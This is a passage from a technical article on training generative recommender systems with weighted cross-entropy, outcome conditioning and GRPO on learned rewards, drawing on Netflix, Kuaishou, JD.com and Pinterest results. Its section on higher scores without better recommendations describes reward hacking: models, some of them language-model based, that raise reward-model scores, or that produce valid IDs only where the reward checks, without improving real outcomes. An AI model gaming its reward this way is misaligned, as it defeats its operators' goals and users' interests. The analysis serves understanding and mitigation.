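| Exponential, estimated return, β = 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.185 | 0.744 | 1.35 | 0.5209 |
| Exponential, yes-or-no return, β = 0.01 | 0.689 | 0.256 | 0.054 | 0.82 | 0.4878 |

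The last two rows use the same formula and the same β, but one uses each item's estimated average return, while the other uses whether each individual user came back. A single return is either 0 or 1, so a showing followed by a return gets $e^{100}$ times the weight of one that wasn't. In effect, this keeps only the showings after which people returned, and 69% of those were showings of A. No other β would help, because with yes-or-no outcomes C's average weight can be at most 1.10 times A's, where 1.10 is the ratio of their return rates.

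The repair therefore depends on good estimates of small effects. If engineers estimated C's return rate at 0.50 instead of 0.53, C's share would drop from 0.74 to 0.13. Estimating the rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 showings of C in that context, or 50,000 showings in total, since C gets 5% of them. The estimates must also measure the causal effect of showing the item, or C's hidden fans would make it look better than it is.

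### Evidence for the weights

Chidambaram and colleagues make the strongest recent case for exponential weights. They compute the weights from observed rewards rather than a reward model's predictions, so training cannot exploit that model's errors. Most of their rewards are star ratings, which give more information about an item than a single return does. When β is 1, a five-star rating counts 55 times as much as a one-star rating, compared with five times under ordinary reward weighting.

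On three public datasets of films and books, exponential weights raised NDCG at 10 by 8.5% to 12.3% over the unweighted model, and ordinary reward weights raised it by 5.4% to 10.2%. On Netflix data, the exponential version scored about twice as high as the ordinary one. Results were best with β between about 0.5 and 1 and worse above and below that range. These are offline scores. On the public datasets, they measure how well the model predicts logged items that people rated at least 4.5, not how people would respond to its recommendations.

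The paper also proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value in a given context falls below the old one's by no more than

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2M/\delta)},$$

where $M$ is the number of items and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise that this grows only slowly with the size of the catalogue. But for yes-or-no returns σ is about 0.5, so with a million items and 95% confidence the permitted loss is 5.9, although a return rate can't fall by more than 1. The guarantee becomes useful only after averaging has removed most of the noise.

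Liang and Vlassis tested their methods on shopping data from YooChoose, giving purchases five times the weight of clicks. Ordinary reward weighting raised the hit rate at 5 only slightly for purchases, from 0.317 to 0.322, and lowered it for clicks from 0.464 to 0.461. Their full method, which used exponential weights and also trained the network to predict future rewards, reached 0.372 for purchases. An earlier method that combined the same kind of prediction task with unweighted cross-entropy had reached 0.366, so most of the gain probably came from the extra task.

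### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to weight examples is to drop the bad ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, treats this as reward-weighted cross-entropy, with ordinary fine-tuning as the case where every remaining example has a reward of one. Next-item training sets that keep only clicks are already filtered this way. In the example, filtering showings by return would give the same 0.689 for A as weighting them by return, because the two calculations are the same.

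Filtering also leaves less data. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of agents that learn to play StarCraft II from recorded games, reports that the smaller dataset made the agents generalise less well. Training on all the games and then fine-tuning on top players' games worked better than training on either set alone.

Netflix's GenPage follows a similar sequence, starting with next-token prediction on homepages that drew positive feedback. Wang and colleagues write that this step mainly teaches the model to imitate the production system, because the loss ignores how large each reward was. They also warn that the model could degenerate if it repeatedly trains on pages generated by its earlier versions.

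Netflix's second stage uses a weighted binary cross-entropy. Each title a member saw becomes a positive or negative example according to the sign of its reward, and the size of the reward sets the weight. A series watched in one night gets more weight than ten minutes of a film, and an abandoned title becomes a negative example. Because the loss measures only how members responded to titles they were shown, the rate at which the earlier system showed each title cancels out, as it does when predicting clicks conditional on exposure. Netflix then adds random titles as negatives, which restores some preference for popular titles but prevents a few chance positive responses from moving an obscure title to the top of the ranking.

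Wang and colleagues interpret the model's output as an estimate of value, but this is only approximately right. Without the random negatives, the loss ranks titles by the ratio of positive to negative reward. For example, a title that earns +3 half the time and −1 otherwise averages 1.0, while one that earns +0.5 in 90% of cases and −0.5 in the rest averages 0.4. The loss still ranks the second title first because its ratio is 9, compared with 3 for the first.

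In a 14-day online test, the best version of GenPage raised Netflix's core engagement metric by 0.24%. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. In an offline comparison that isolated the next-token stage, the model ranked a bad title above a good one about 9% of the time without that stage and 8% with it, which supports keeping cross-entropy for pre-training.

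### Netflix's GenRec

GenRec combines filtering with reward weights. Li and colleagues take a language model already trained on Netflix data and train it to rank titles. They use only high-quality events, such as long plays and strong explicit feedback, as positive examples, and they set different thresholds for different kinds of content. They expected training on raw interactions to pull the model away from Netflix's goals. The model might favour binge-watching over discovery, videos over games, or immediate clicks over exploration and retention.

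Netflix corrects for this with two groups of rewards. The first uses proxies learned from past data to estimate how strongly an engagement predicts long-term outcomes. It gives more weight to viewing that encourages members to return, explore more of the catalogue or stay engaged. The second adjusts the balance between films, series, games, live events and podcasts, and between new and established titles. The training code combines the rewards into one weight per example and multiplies that example's ranking loss by it.

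GenRec achieved its 1.6% gain in MRR with about one-fortieth as many labelled examples in the ranking stage as the production ranker used. This comparison excludes the data used to build the underlying language model, so the whole system may not have needed less data. Besides the 0.006% gain in the core metric, both short-term and long-term measures improved significantly in the four-week online test.

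GenRec, trained with weighted cross-entropy, beat a mature production system, but the weights may not be the reason, because GenRec also differed in its architecture, inputs and training data. Testing the weights would require comparing GenRec trained with and without them. Netflix also tried reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which showed further gains in preliminary experiments. Training with them took a lot of resources, so Netflix postponed them and kept the weighted loss for its simplicity and stability.

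### Conditioning on the outcome

An engineer can add the outcome to the model's inputs instead of weighting examples. During training, the model receives the outcome that followed each logged choice and learns to predict the choice. When the service makes a recommendation, the engineer supplies the desired outcome. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 method described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, uses the total future reward as the outcome, and the operator sets it to a high value when the model is in use.

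Pinterest uses the idea to find candidates. *PinRec* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict the next Pin given the action the user took on it, such as a save or a click. At serving time, the model produces separate candidates for each action, and engineers set each action's share of the list. They can change these shares without retraining the model, which they can't do with reward weights.

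Conditioning on an action steers PinRec's recommendations as intended. In offline tests, conditioning on the action the user actually took raised recall by 1.9% for saves, 1.4% for ordinary clicks and 6.2% for clicks through to other sites, compared with an unconditioned model. Conditioning on a different action lowered recall. On the live home feed, conditioning more candidates on saves and fewer on clicks raised the save rate of PinRec's recommendations and lowered their click rate.

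The table gives the home-feed results relative to Pinterest without PinRec. A fulfilled session is one in which the user takes at least one action.

| Measure | Unconditioned | Conditioned | Conditioned, several predictions per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled sessions | +0.02% | +0.21% | +0.28% |
| Unfulfilled sessions | −0.28% | −0.89% | −0.78% |
| Time spent | −0.02% | +0.16% | +0.55% |
| Clicks across the site | +0.58% | +1.76% | +1.73% |

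Conditioning appears to help, but the comparison is biased in its favor because Agarwal and colleagues tried five ways of dividing the list for each conditioned version and reported the one with the best result for fulfilled sessions. The largest gain in saves they report, 4.2% in search, came from the unconditioned model. PinRec can be conditioned only on immediate actions, so the tests don't show whether conditioning works for retention.

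There is good reason to doubt that it would. By Bayes' rule, a model conditioned on outcome $o$ learns

$$p(a\mid x,o) = \frac{\mu(a\mid x)\,P(o\mid x,a)}{P(o\mid x)}.$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the same policy that reward weighting gives. Given a return as the condition, the model in the example produces A 69% of the time because most people who returned had seen A, though nearly all of them would have returned anyway.

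Conditioning credits an item for whatever followed it, including luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with a gambling problem. The log contains three actions equally often. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the operator asks for a reward of 1, the model takes the safe action two thirds of the time and the gamble one third of the time, because those are their shares of the logged actions that paid 1. Its average reward is −0.17, and more data wouldn't improve it.

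Exponential weights on raw outcomes have a similar flaw. With β = 1, a film that everyone rates four stars gets an average weight of 55. A film that half the audience rates five stars and half rates two stars gets 78, even though its average rating is lower.

Replacing each outcome with the average for similar choices removes the luck. Paster and colleagues group past sequences so that a sequence's group gives no information about chance events, then condition on each group's average reward. On the gambling problem, their method received the maximum reward of 1.0, while ordinary conditioning received −0.02. In the running example, labelling every showing with its item's estimated return rate and asking for 0.53 would produce C every time. As with exponential weights, this works only if the estimates are good.

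### How far the repairs reach

Weights and conditions deal best with competing objectives. If the log records every showing, the operator can weight each one by any combination of clicks, minutes and likes, so the frequency of events no longer sets their importance. However, the result still depends on how often each item was shown in the past. If a click counts as 1 and a minute as 0.1, C is the most valuable item, but ordinary reward weighting gives B a probability of 0.50 and C only 0.12. Exponential weights with a small enough β can correct this. PinRec's approach also lets the operator adjust the balance between objectives.

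For delayed outcomes, weighting and conditioning can both use retention as the reward, and a log of everything shown also includes the last recommendation before a user left. But it is hard to estimate how much each recommendation contributed to retention. Netflix tries to do this with proxies, and errors in the proxies carry over into the weighted loss.

These methods help less with business constraints. Netflix's rebalancing rewards can increase the share of games, but they work like a fixed bonus and can't guarantee a quota. Filtering the training data does help with a new ban. If engineers remove all of A's past interactions before retraining, the model that minimizes loss on the remaining data gives A zero probability immediately, instead of after weeks of new data, although the service still needs to filter the output.

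For logs without exploration, exponential weights can promote an item that the old recommender rarely showed, but the result depends heavily on a few examples. In the running example, C accounts for 5% of the showings but 74% of the total weight. None of the repairs works for items that the old recommender never showed, because the log has no examples of them to weight and no outcomes to condition on.

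## Reinforcement learning on a learned reward

Reward weights and conditions can only use the examples in the log. A reward model, which learns to score recommendations, can also score items that no user has seen. Kuaishou and JD.com therefore pre-train a recommender with cross-entropy, let it generate recommendations, and train it further on the reward model's scores. This objective no longer includes the old recommender's exposure probabilities, but they still affect the result because the reward model learned from the old recommender's log.

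### One training step

Most of these systems use a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which AI developers also use to train language models on mathematics problems. For a user context $x$, one step works as follows:

1. The current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a group of $G$ items, $o_1, \dots, o_G$.
2. The reward model gives each item a score $r_i$.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each item an advantage $A_i$.
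4. The optimiser raises the probability of items with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others.

In the last step, the optimiser maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid x)}.$$

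The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much an item's probability has changed since the model generated it. Once a good item's ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, or a bad item's ratio drops below $1-\epsilon$, the clipped term no longer pushes it further. The KL term penalises divergence from a reference model, usually the pre-trained one. With semantic IDs, the formula usually applies to each token.

Suppose the catalogue holds four videos and the model generates all of them. The scores average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.158.

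| Video | Probability | Reward score | Advantage | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 0.40 | 0.1 | −1.26 | 0.317 |
| Football clip | 0.30 | 0.2 | −0.63 | 0.279 |
| Documentary | 0.20 | 0.4 | +0.63 | 0.255 |
| Concert | 0.10 | 0.5 | +1.26 | 0.149 |

A first gradient step of size 1 moves each video's softmax score by a quarter of its advantage, which raises the average reward from 0.230 to 0.264.

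Cross-entropy raises the probability of only the logged item, whereas here the concert gains probability even if no logged user ever watched it. Apart from the rescaling within each group, training increases the expected reward score, $\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\hat r(x,a)$, which doesn't include μ. In the earlier three-item example, the policy would learn to always show C if the reward model scored click chances correctly, or B if it scored minutes correctly, and in both cases item A would lose the advantage it got from past exposure.

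Dividing by the standard deviation makes the model learn as much from tiny score differences as from large ones. For example, scores of 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, warn that when scores bunch together, as in the first set, the update mostly follows the reward model's noise.

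The choice of candidates also matters. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an item discarded by beam search never enters the group, so it gets no score, even if the reward model would have scored it highly. Even so, beam search worked better than random sampling in Kuaishou's tests, with gains of 1.76% and 1.16% in time spent in the app.

### Measured gains

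An experiment at JD.com separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of the system. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of GenRec on the JD.com app's homepage for a month, each on 10% of traffic, and compared both with the existing system.

| Version of JD.com's GenRec | Clicks | Transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | +8.5% | +7.3% |
| With reinforcement learning added | +9.5% | +8.7% |

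Reinforcement learning therefore added about 0.9% to clicks and 1.3% to transactions. Both versions beat the existing system by a statistically significant margin, but the paper gives no test of the difference between them. Most of the gain came from the version trained by cross-entropy, which learned to output a whole page of items instead of a single next item, starting with those the user ordered, then those they clicked and then those they only saw.

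For Kuaishou's OneRec, the best-known figures measure the whole system. The *OneRec Technical Report* contains three different comparisons:

| Comparison | Time in main app | Time in Lite app |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec with the P-Score reward, against OneRec without it | +0.26% | +0.22% |
| OneRec with reinforcement learning, against the old system | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing among its candidates | +0.54% | +1.24% |

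The last two rows come from a one-week test on 5% of traffic. The P-Score, which combines predictions of several kinds of engagement, improved OneRec, but the final selection by a reward model accounts for nearly all of the 0.54% and 1.24% gains. The full system also raised Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure by 0.05% in the main app and 0.08% in the Lite version. The company counts a 0.01% change in this measure as significant.

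The benefits of training on a reward and selecting by a reward partly overlap. In the tests that rewarded only predicted views, reinforcement learning added 0.49 percentage points to time in the app when OneRec generated 32 candidates, but only 0.09 points with 512. With a long list, the final selection can find good items that the model ranked low. Reinforcement learning moves those items up, so the service needs fewer candidates and less computation.

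### Invalid IDs and unstable updates

After Kuaishou added reinforcement learning to OneRec, more than half of the semantic IDs the model generated belonged to no video. Its engineers attribute this to a "squeezing effect" of negative advantages. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, and only the last is invalid. One gradient step of size 1 against the third token lowers it to 0.019. The step also lowers the second token to 0.057, because the freed probability goes to the leading token, which rises to 0.92. After many such steps, some valid tokens are as unlikely as invalid ones, so the model's probabilities no longer separate the two.

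Kuaishou fixed this with a format reward. For each user, the training code picks five of 128 generated IDs at random, gives the valid ones an advantage of 1 and ignores the invalid ones, since penalizing them would cause more squeezing. The share of valid IDs rose to 95%, and time spent in the app rose by 0.13%. An earlier version rewarded only the five most likely IDs. Those soon became always valid, but the share of valid IDs among all 128 rose and then fell, because the model had learned to produce valid IDs only where the reward applied.

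Negative advantages can also destabilise training, because GRPO's clip doesn't limit their gradients when the probability ratio $\rho$ is high. Suppose an item had a probability of 0.001 when the model generated it, and updates for similar items have since raised its probability $\pi$ to 0.02, so $\rho$ is 20. If the item's advantage is −1, the size of the gradient on its softmax score is proportional to $\rho(1-\pi)$, which is 19.6. The same quantity is less than 1 for a typical item, so a few items with high ratios can dominate an update.

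Kuaishou's first remedy was to cap the ratio for negative advantages. Its second, gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO), appeared in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). For items with negative advantages, GBPO replaces the ratio with

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\max(\pi_{\text{old}},\ 1-\pi_\theta)},$$

and treats the denominator as a constant when it computes the gradient. In the example, the push falls from 19.6 to 0.02. This is the push that binary cross-entropy would give to a negative example, and it vanishes as the item's probability approaches zero. For positive advantages, the denominator is the larger of the old and current probabilities, so no example loses its gradient to clipping.

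Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, compared GBPO with GRPO and four of its variants on reviews of games from Steam, training each method three times. GBPO's advantage was stability, as the hit rate collapsed in all 15 runs of the other methods and in none of GBPO's. The other methods' best checkpoints before the collapse were about as accurate as GBPO's, with hit rates at 10 between 0.087 and 0.091, compared with 0.090 for GBPO and 0.076 before reinforcement learning.

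A simpler alternative, tested on Amazon data, trains the recommender to match the reward model's distribution over candidates, without reinforcement learning. Each approach did better on six of the twelve accuracy measures. At least on these datasets, much of the benefit seems to come from the information in the reward model, which an engineer can transfer to the recommender in other ways.

### Higher scores without better recommendations

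Even a stable optimiser can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score a reward model gives without improving the outcome it stands for. Kuaishou saw this in OneRec when it compared drawing candidates from the frozen pre-trained model with drawing them from the model as it learned. The second method raised the predicted view rate by 5.6%, but the gain in app time over the old system only rose from 1.51% to 1.56%. Kuaishou attributes this "slight reward hacking" to a poorly defined reward.

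At JD.com, the model generated valid IDs that got reasonable scores but had little to do with the user's interests. Zou and colleagues added a gate that sets the reward to zero for irrelevant items. Without the gate, GRPO slightly raised the score of the model's top item, from 0.1027 to 0.1045, while the hit rate at 50 fell from 0.719 to 0.698. With the gate and a cross-entropy term, the score reached 0.121 and the hit rate 0.744.

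Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, found a much larger gap with their method, ReRe. They compared several rewards on Amazon's industrial and scientific products. One was a collaborative reward, the score that the older next-item model SASRec gives an item for the user. Another was the similarity between the item's text and the true next item's text. Both rewards kept rising during training while accuracy fell. NDCG at 10 ended at 0.041 and 0.039, compared with 0.122 for a rule that gives 1 for the exact next item and 0 for anything else.

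The rule is hard to hack, but it brings back the original problem. Its expected reward in a context is $\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(a\mid x)$, where $q$ is the distribution of the next logged interaction. The best policy therefore always shows the item with the highest $q$, which is A in the three-item example. Tan and colleagues also measured accuracy against the log, which favours the rule. Still, a two-thirds drop in accuracy with the learned reward is too large to dismiss as an artefact of the metric.

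Training can also damage a model in ways that accuracy doesn't show. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Amazon beauty and sports purchases, again with SASRec's scores as the reward. They counted how many different items the model ranked first across all test users.

| Training | Beauty: different top items | Beauty: hit rate at 10 | Sports: different top items | Sports: hit rate at 10 |
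|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 0.0851 | 840 | 0.0473 |
| SASRec's score as the reward | 837 | 0.0843 | 169 | 0.0418 |
| Each item's average score only | 32 | 0.0318 | 15 | 0.0306 |
| Score minus the item's average | 1,830 | 0.0813 | 699 | 0.0433 |
| The same, divided by the item's standard deviation | 1,915 | 0.0818 | 1,652 | 0.0464 |

With the plain reward, the number of different top items fell by 36% for beauty and 80% for sports. The researchers call such a large fall exposure collapse. The hit rate hardly changed for beauty and fell by 12% for sports. SASRec itself produced varied results when it ranked the catalogue directly, putting 3,407 different beauty items and 1,356 different sports items first.

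To find the cause, the researchers split each score into two parts:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i).$$

The item mean $m(i)$ is the item's average score over many users, and the residual $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is the difference between this user's score and that average. Training on the mean alone left 32 and 15 different top items, so the mean can cause collapse by itself. This is probably because the mean pushes the model in the same direction for every user, whereas the model has to learn the residual separately for different tastes.

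The correction subtracts each item's mean score from its score for a given user. Suppose a bestselling shampoo averages 5.0 and scores 5.2 for some user, while a niche one averages 2.0 and scores 4.0. The bestseller has the higher plain reward, but the corrected rewards are 0.2 and 2.0, so the niche shampoo ranks first. The result is then divided by the item's standard deviation, which stops items with widely varying scores from dominating. A KL penalty ten times stronger hardly helped, leaving 847 and 192 different top items.

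Some products have high averages for good reason, and subtracting the mean ignores this. If nearly everyone likes a shampoo, the corrected reward gives it no credit for that. Compared with the plain reward, the correction slightly lowered the hit rate for beauty products but raised it for sports products. The tests were offline, so they can't show whether shoppers would prefer the more varied recommendations.

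A similar bias appears when a teacher model supervises the recommender's own output token by token. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* that the recommender picks up the teacher's preference for popular items, generates more of them, and then receives even more training on them. They trained separate teachers for popular and unpopular items and added the logged IDs of unpopular items to the training.

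### What the reward model has not seen

The reward model has to predict whether a user would have liked a video, because no program can check this the way it can check the answer to a mathematics problem. The model learns from logged responses, so its score for an item the old recommender never showed is only a guess. Generating that item during training doesn't test the guess, since no user sees it. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) names such unreliable scores for unfamiliar outputs as a cause of reward hacking.

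Even unbiased predictions can mislead a policy that searches for the highest one. Suppose the old recommender never showed 1,000 videos, each of which people would click 10% of the time. The reward model predicts their click rates with independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will average about 0.26. A policy trained on these predictions will prefer that video to B, which the reward model correctly scores at 0.20. The policy's score will rise from 0.20 to 0.26, but its click rate will fall from 20% to 10%.

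Xu and colleagues measured how much JD.com's production ranker could add as a reward model. They generated 50 candidates per user and ordered them by the generative model's probabilities, then by the ranker's scores. The item the user chose had an average position of 15.8 in the first ordering and 15.3 in the second. With 128 candidates, the ranker did slightly worse than the generative model, averaging 35.9 against 35.6. Xu and colleagues think this is because longer lists contain more items unlike those the ranker learned from.

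The ranker looked far more useful when the generative model had placed the chosen item outside the top third. Among 50 candidates, it moved such items from an average position of 30 to 19. Part of this improvement comes from selecting cases where the generative model did badly, since even a random order would have moved them to about 25. The rest suggests that the ranker has learned something the generative model hasn't.

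Once a generative recommender is live, the company can train it on users' real responses instead of predicted ones. Kuaishou did this for the second version of OneRec, after OneRec was handling a quarter of requests. It compared how long each user watched a video with how long that user had watched earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter of videos by this measure got an advantage of +1, those with explicit negative feedback got −1, and the rest were dropped from training. For videos recommended by the old system, GBPO makes the same update on a positive example as ordinary cross-entropy, so on those videos the method amounts to filtering the log and adding a penalty for dislikes.

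The results depended heavily on which system's recommendations users had responded to. Kuaishou trained one model only on responses to the old system's recommendations and another on a mix that included responses to OneRec's. The two models had about the same number of training examples. Both changes below are relative to the first version of OneRec in the main app.

| Measure | Old system's recommendations only | OneRec's recommendations included |
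|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

This is the best evidence in Kuaishou's reports that responses to a model's own recommendations contain information that the old log lacks. It doesn't show that real feedback always beats a reward model. In another comparison using the new architecture, real feedback raised time in the app slightly more than the reward model did (0.299% versus 0.269%) but raised comments much less (0.9% versus 15.5%). The feedback reward depended mainly on playing time, whereas the reward model combined several objectives.

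Real feedback is also missing for videos the new system doesn't show. When OneRec-V2 handled every request for 1% of users, views of new videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite version. Kuaishou doesn't isolate the cause, but users have to see a new video before they can give it positive feedback.

### The cross-entropy anchor

Because reward scores are unreliable for recommendations unlike those in the logged data, most of these systems keep a cross-entropy term during reinforcement learning. OneRec drops GRPO's KL penalty and relies on cross-entropy training alongside reinforcement learning, after filtering out the half of sessions with the least playing time. JD.com adds a cross-entropy loss on items users clicked or ordered. With the relevance gate in place, this loss raised the hit rate at 50 from 0.725 to 0.744 and cut the share of invalid IDs from 6.0% to 2.7%. Zheng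 and colleagues give the same term a weight of 0.1 and describe it as a "distributional anchor" that limits reward hacking.

A simplified version of the objective shows how the anchor works. Without GRPO's normalisation and clipping, training in one context maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\hat r(x,a) + \alpha\sum_a q(a\mid x)\ln\pi(a\mid x).$$

For items in the log, setting the derivative to zero under the condition that probabilities sum to one gives

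$$\pi(a\mid x) = \frac{\alpha\,q(a\mid x)}{\lambda - \hat r(x,a)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every logged item keeps some probability, so the policy can't collapse onto a single item.

In the three-item example, with correct click chances as rewards, $\alpha = 1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, close to the cross-entropy model's. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the probabilities become 0.16, 0.16 and 0.68, and clicks per showing rise from 0.190 to 0.321. Weakening the anchor helps here because the rewards are correct.

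Xu and colleagues vary how much the reward influences training from one example to the next. Their method always applies cross-entropy and adds GRPO only when the generative model ranks the chosen item poorly and the ranker scores it clearly above irrelevant ones. This raised the hit rate at 10 from 11.0% to 12.2% at the best checkpoint, and in an online test a measure of product page views rose by 0.43%. But the second condition requires the ranker to agree with the logged choice, so the method cannot use the reward where the log has no chosen item.

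The fixed anchor has the same trade-off. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 0.60 to an item E that the old recommender never showed. With $\alpha = 0.1$, E gets 74% of the probability, which is very good if the score is right and very bad if nobody likes E. With $\alpha = 1$, E gets nothing, whether or not people like it.

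## Whether the long-term objective is the right one

Reward weights, reinforcement learning and exploration all help an operator reach a chosen goal, usually more engagement, retention or revenue. If that goal is bad for users, reaching it more efficiently harms them more. Some researchers worry that a system rewarded for retention could learn to change people so that they are easier to retain. Next-item cross-entropy does not reward retention, so its lack of a long-term objective might be an advantage.

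### Four candidates for the objective

An operator who wants "better recommendations" could have any of four goals in mind.

| Goal | Usual evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What users do | Clicks, viewing time, return visits | People repeat things they regret |
| What users say they want | Surveys, settings, written requests | People ask for documentaries and then watch something else |
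| What is good for users | Well-being, knowledge or lasting satisfaction, which services rarely observe | Somebody has to decide what counts as good |
| What the firm earns | Sales, subscriptions, advertising | A subscriber who forgets to cancel pays as much as one who watches daily |

Retention is a user behaviour, so it is only a proxy for welfare or revenue. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more or may hope the host will take the bowl away, so even a well-meaning host could be wrong to refill it.

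### When more use means less welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one deliberate, and treat the deliberate one's preferences as what the user really wants. The platform in the model cares only about users' welfare, but it can observe only their behaviour.

Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the deliberate side while its interest lasts, and costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the deliberate side stays interested with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, the user leaves unless the latest item appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability $p$. The paper calls $p$ the content's "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the expected net value $U$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

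$$U = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term of each formula covers the items seen while the deliberate side is interested, and the second covers those that follow on impulse. If $U$ would be negative, the deliberate side decides not to visit. With $\bar v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, the model gives:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
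|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | None, the user quits | 0 |

Visits are longest when the user gets no benefit from them. If the content becomes slightly more moreish, the user quits "cold turkey", which would puzzle an operator who had seen engagement rise steadily until then.

The operator can't tell from visit length whether content has become better or merely harder to stop viewing. If $p$ stayed at zero and $q$ rose from 0.9 to 13/14, people would also see 14 items per visit, but the net value would be 7 instead of 1. Moreish content can also be good for users. If each item's value were $1.5 + 0.4p$, users would be best off at $p = 0.5$, with 11 items per visit and a net value of 6. The longest visits, of about 18.6 items, would again have a net value of zero.

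In this model, retention is a better objective than visit length because the deliberate side decides whether to visit. Suppose $W$ varies from day to day. With $p = 0$, the user visits whenever $W$ is below 1.5, but with $p = 0.8$ only when it is below about 1.07. More moreish content therefore makes visits longer but less frequent. This is a good argument for preferring retention to viewing time, but it assumes that people open the app deliberately. If they open it out of habit, return visits, like visit length, can increase without benefiting them. The model also leaves out how, in addiction, past use changes what a person wants later.

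### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter, now X. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

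The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

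Participants were less keen on the political tweets that engagement ranking chose, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. But participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, so the audit doesn't support the broader claim that engagement ranking shows people things they don't want. The audit took a single snapshot of each timeline and didn't measure retention, so it can't show whether the political tweets eventually drove people away.

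Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline ranked by stated preference, using the ten tweets each participant most wanted from the roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. Because the simulation had only about twenty tweets per participant to choose from, it can't show what would happen on a full service.

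### Newer experiments

How a service asks people what they want seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. Participants who entered their preferences by hand in a structured format preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

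Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young American adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants' feeds used more reliable sources than a feed built to maximise engagement, and the participants found their own feeds more satisfying. The study can't show how common the gap between wishes and behaviour is, because the researchers selected people who had that gap. Designing a feed for someone else is also easier than sticking to it oneself.

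Kuaishou has tried stated preferences at scale. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model that learns from answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Kuaishou asks it on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those requests get a response, so someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer less than once every 100 days on average. A separate part of the network learns from the answers so that clicks and watch times don't dominate training, and the main ranking is then trained to agree with it. In online tests, this improved Kuaishou's satisfaction measures.

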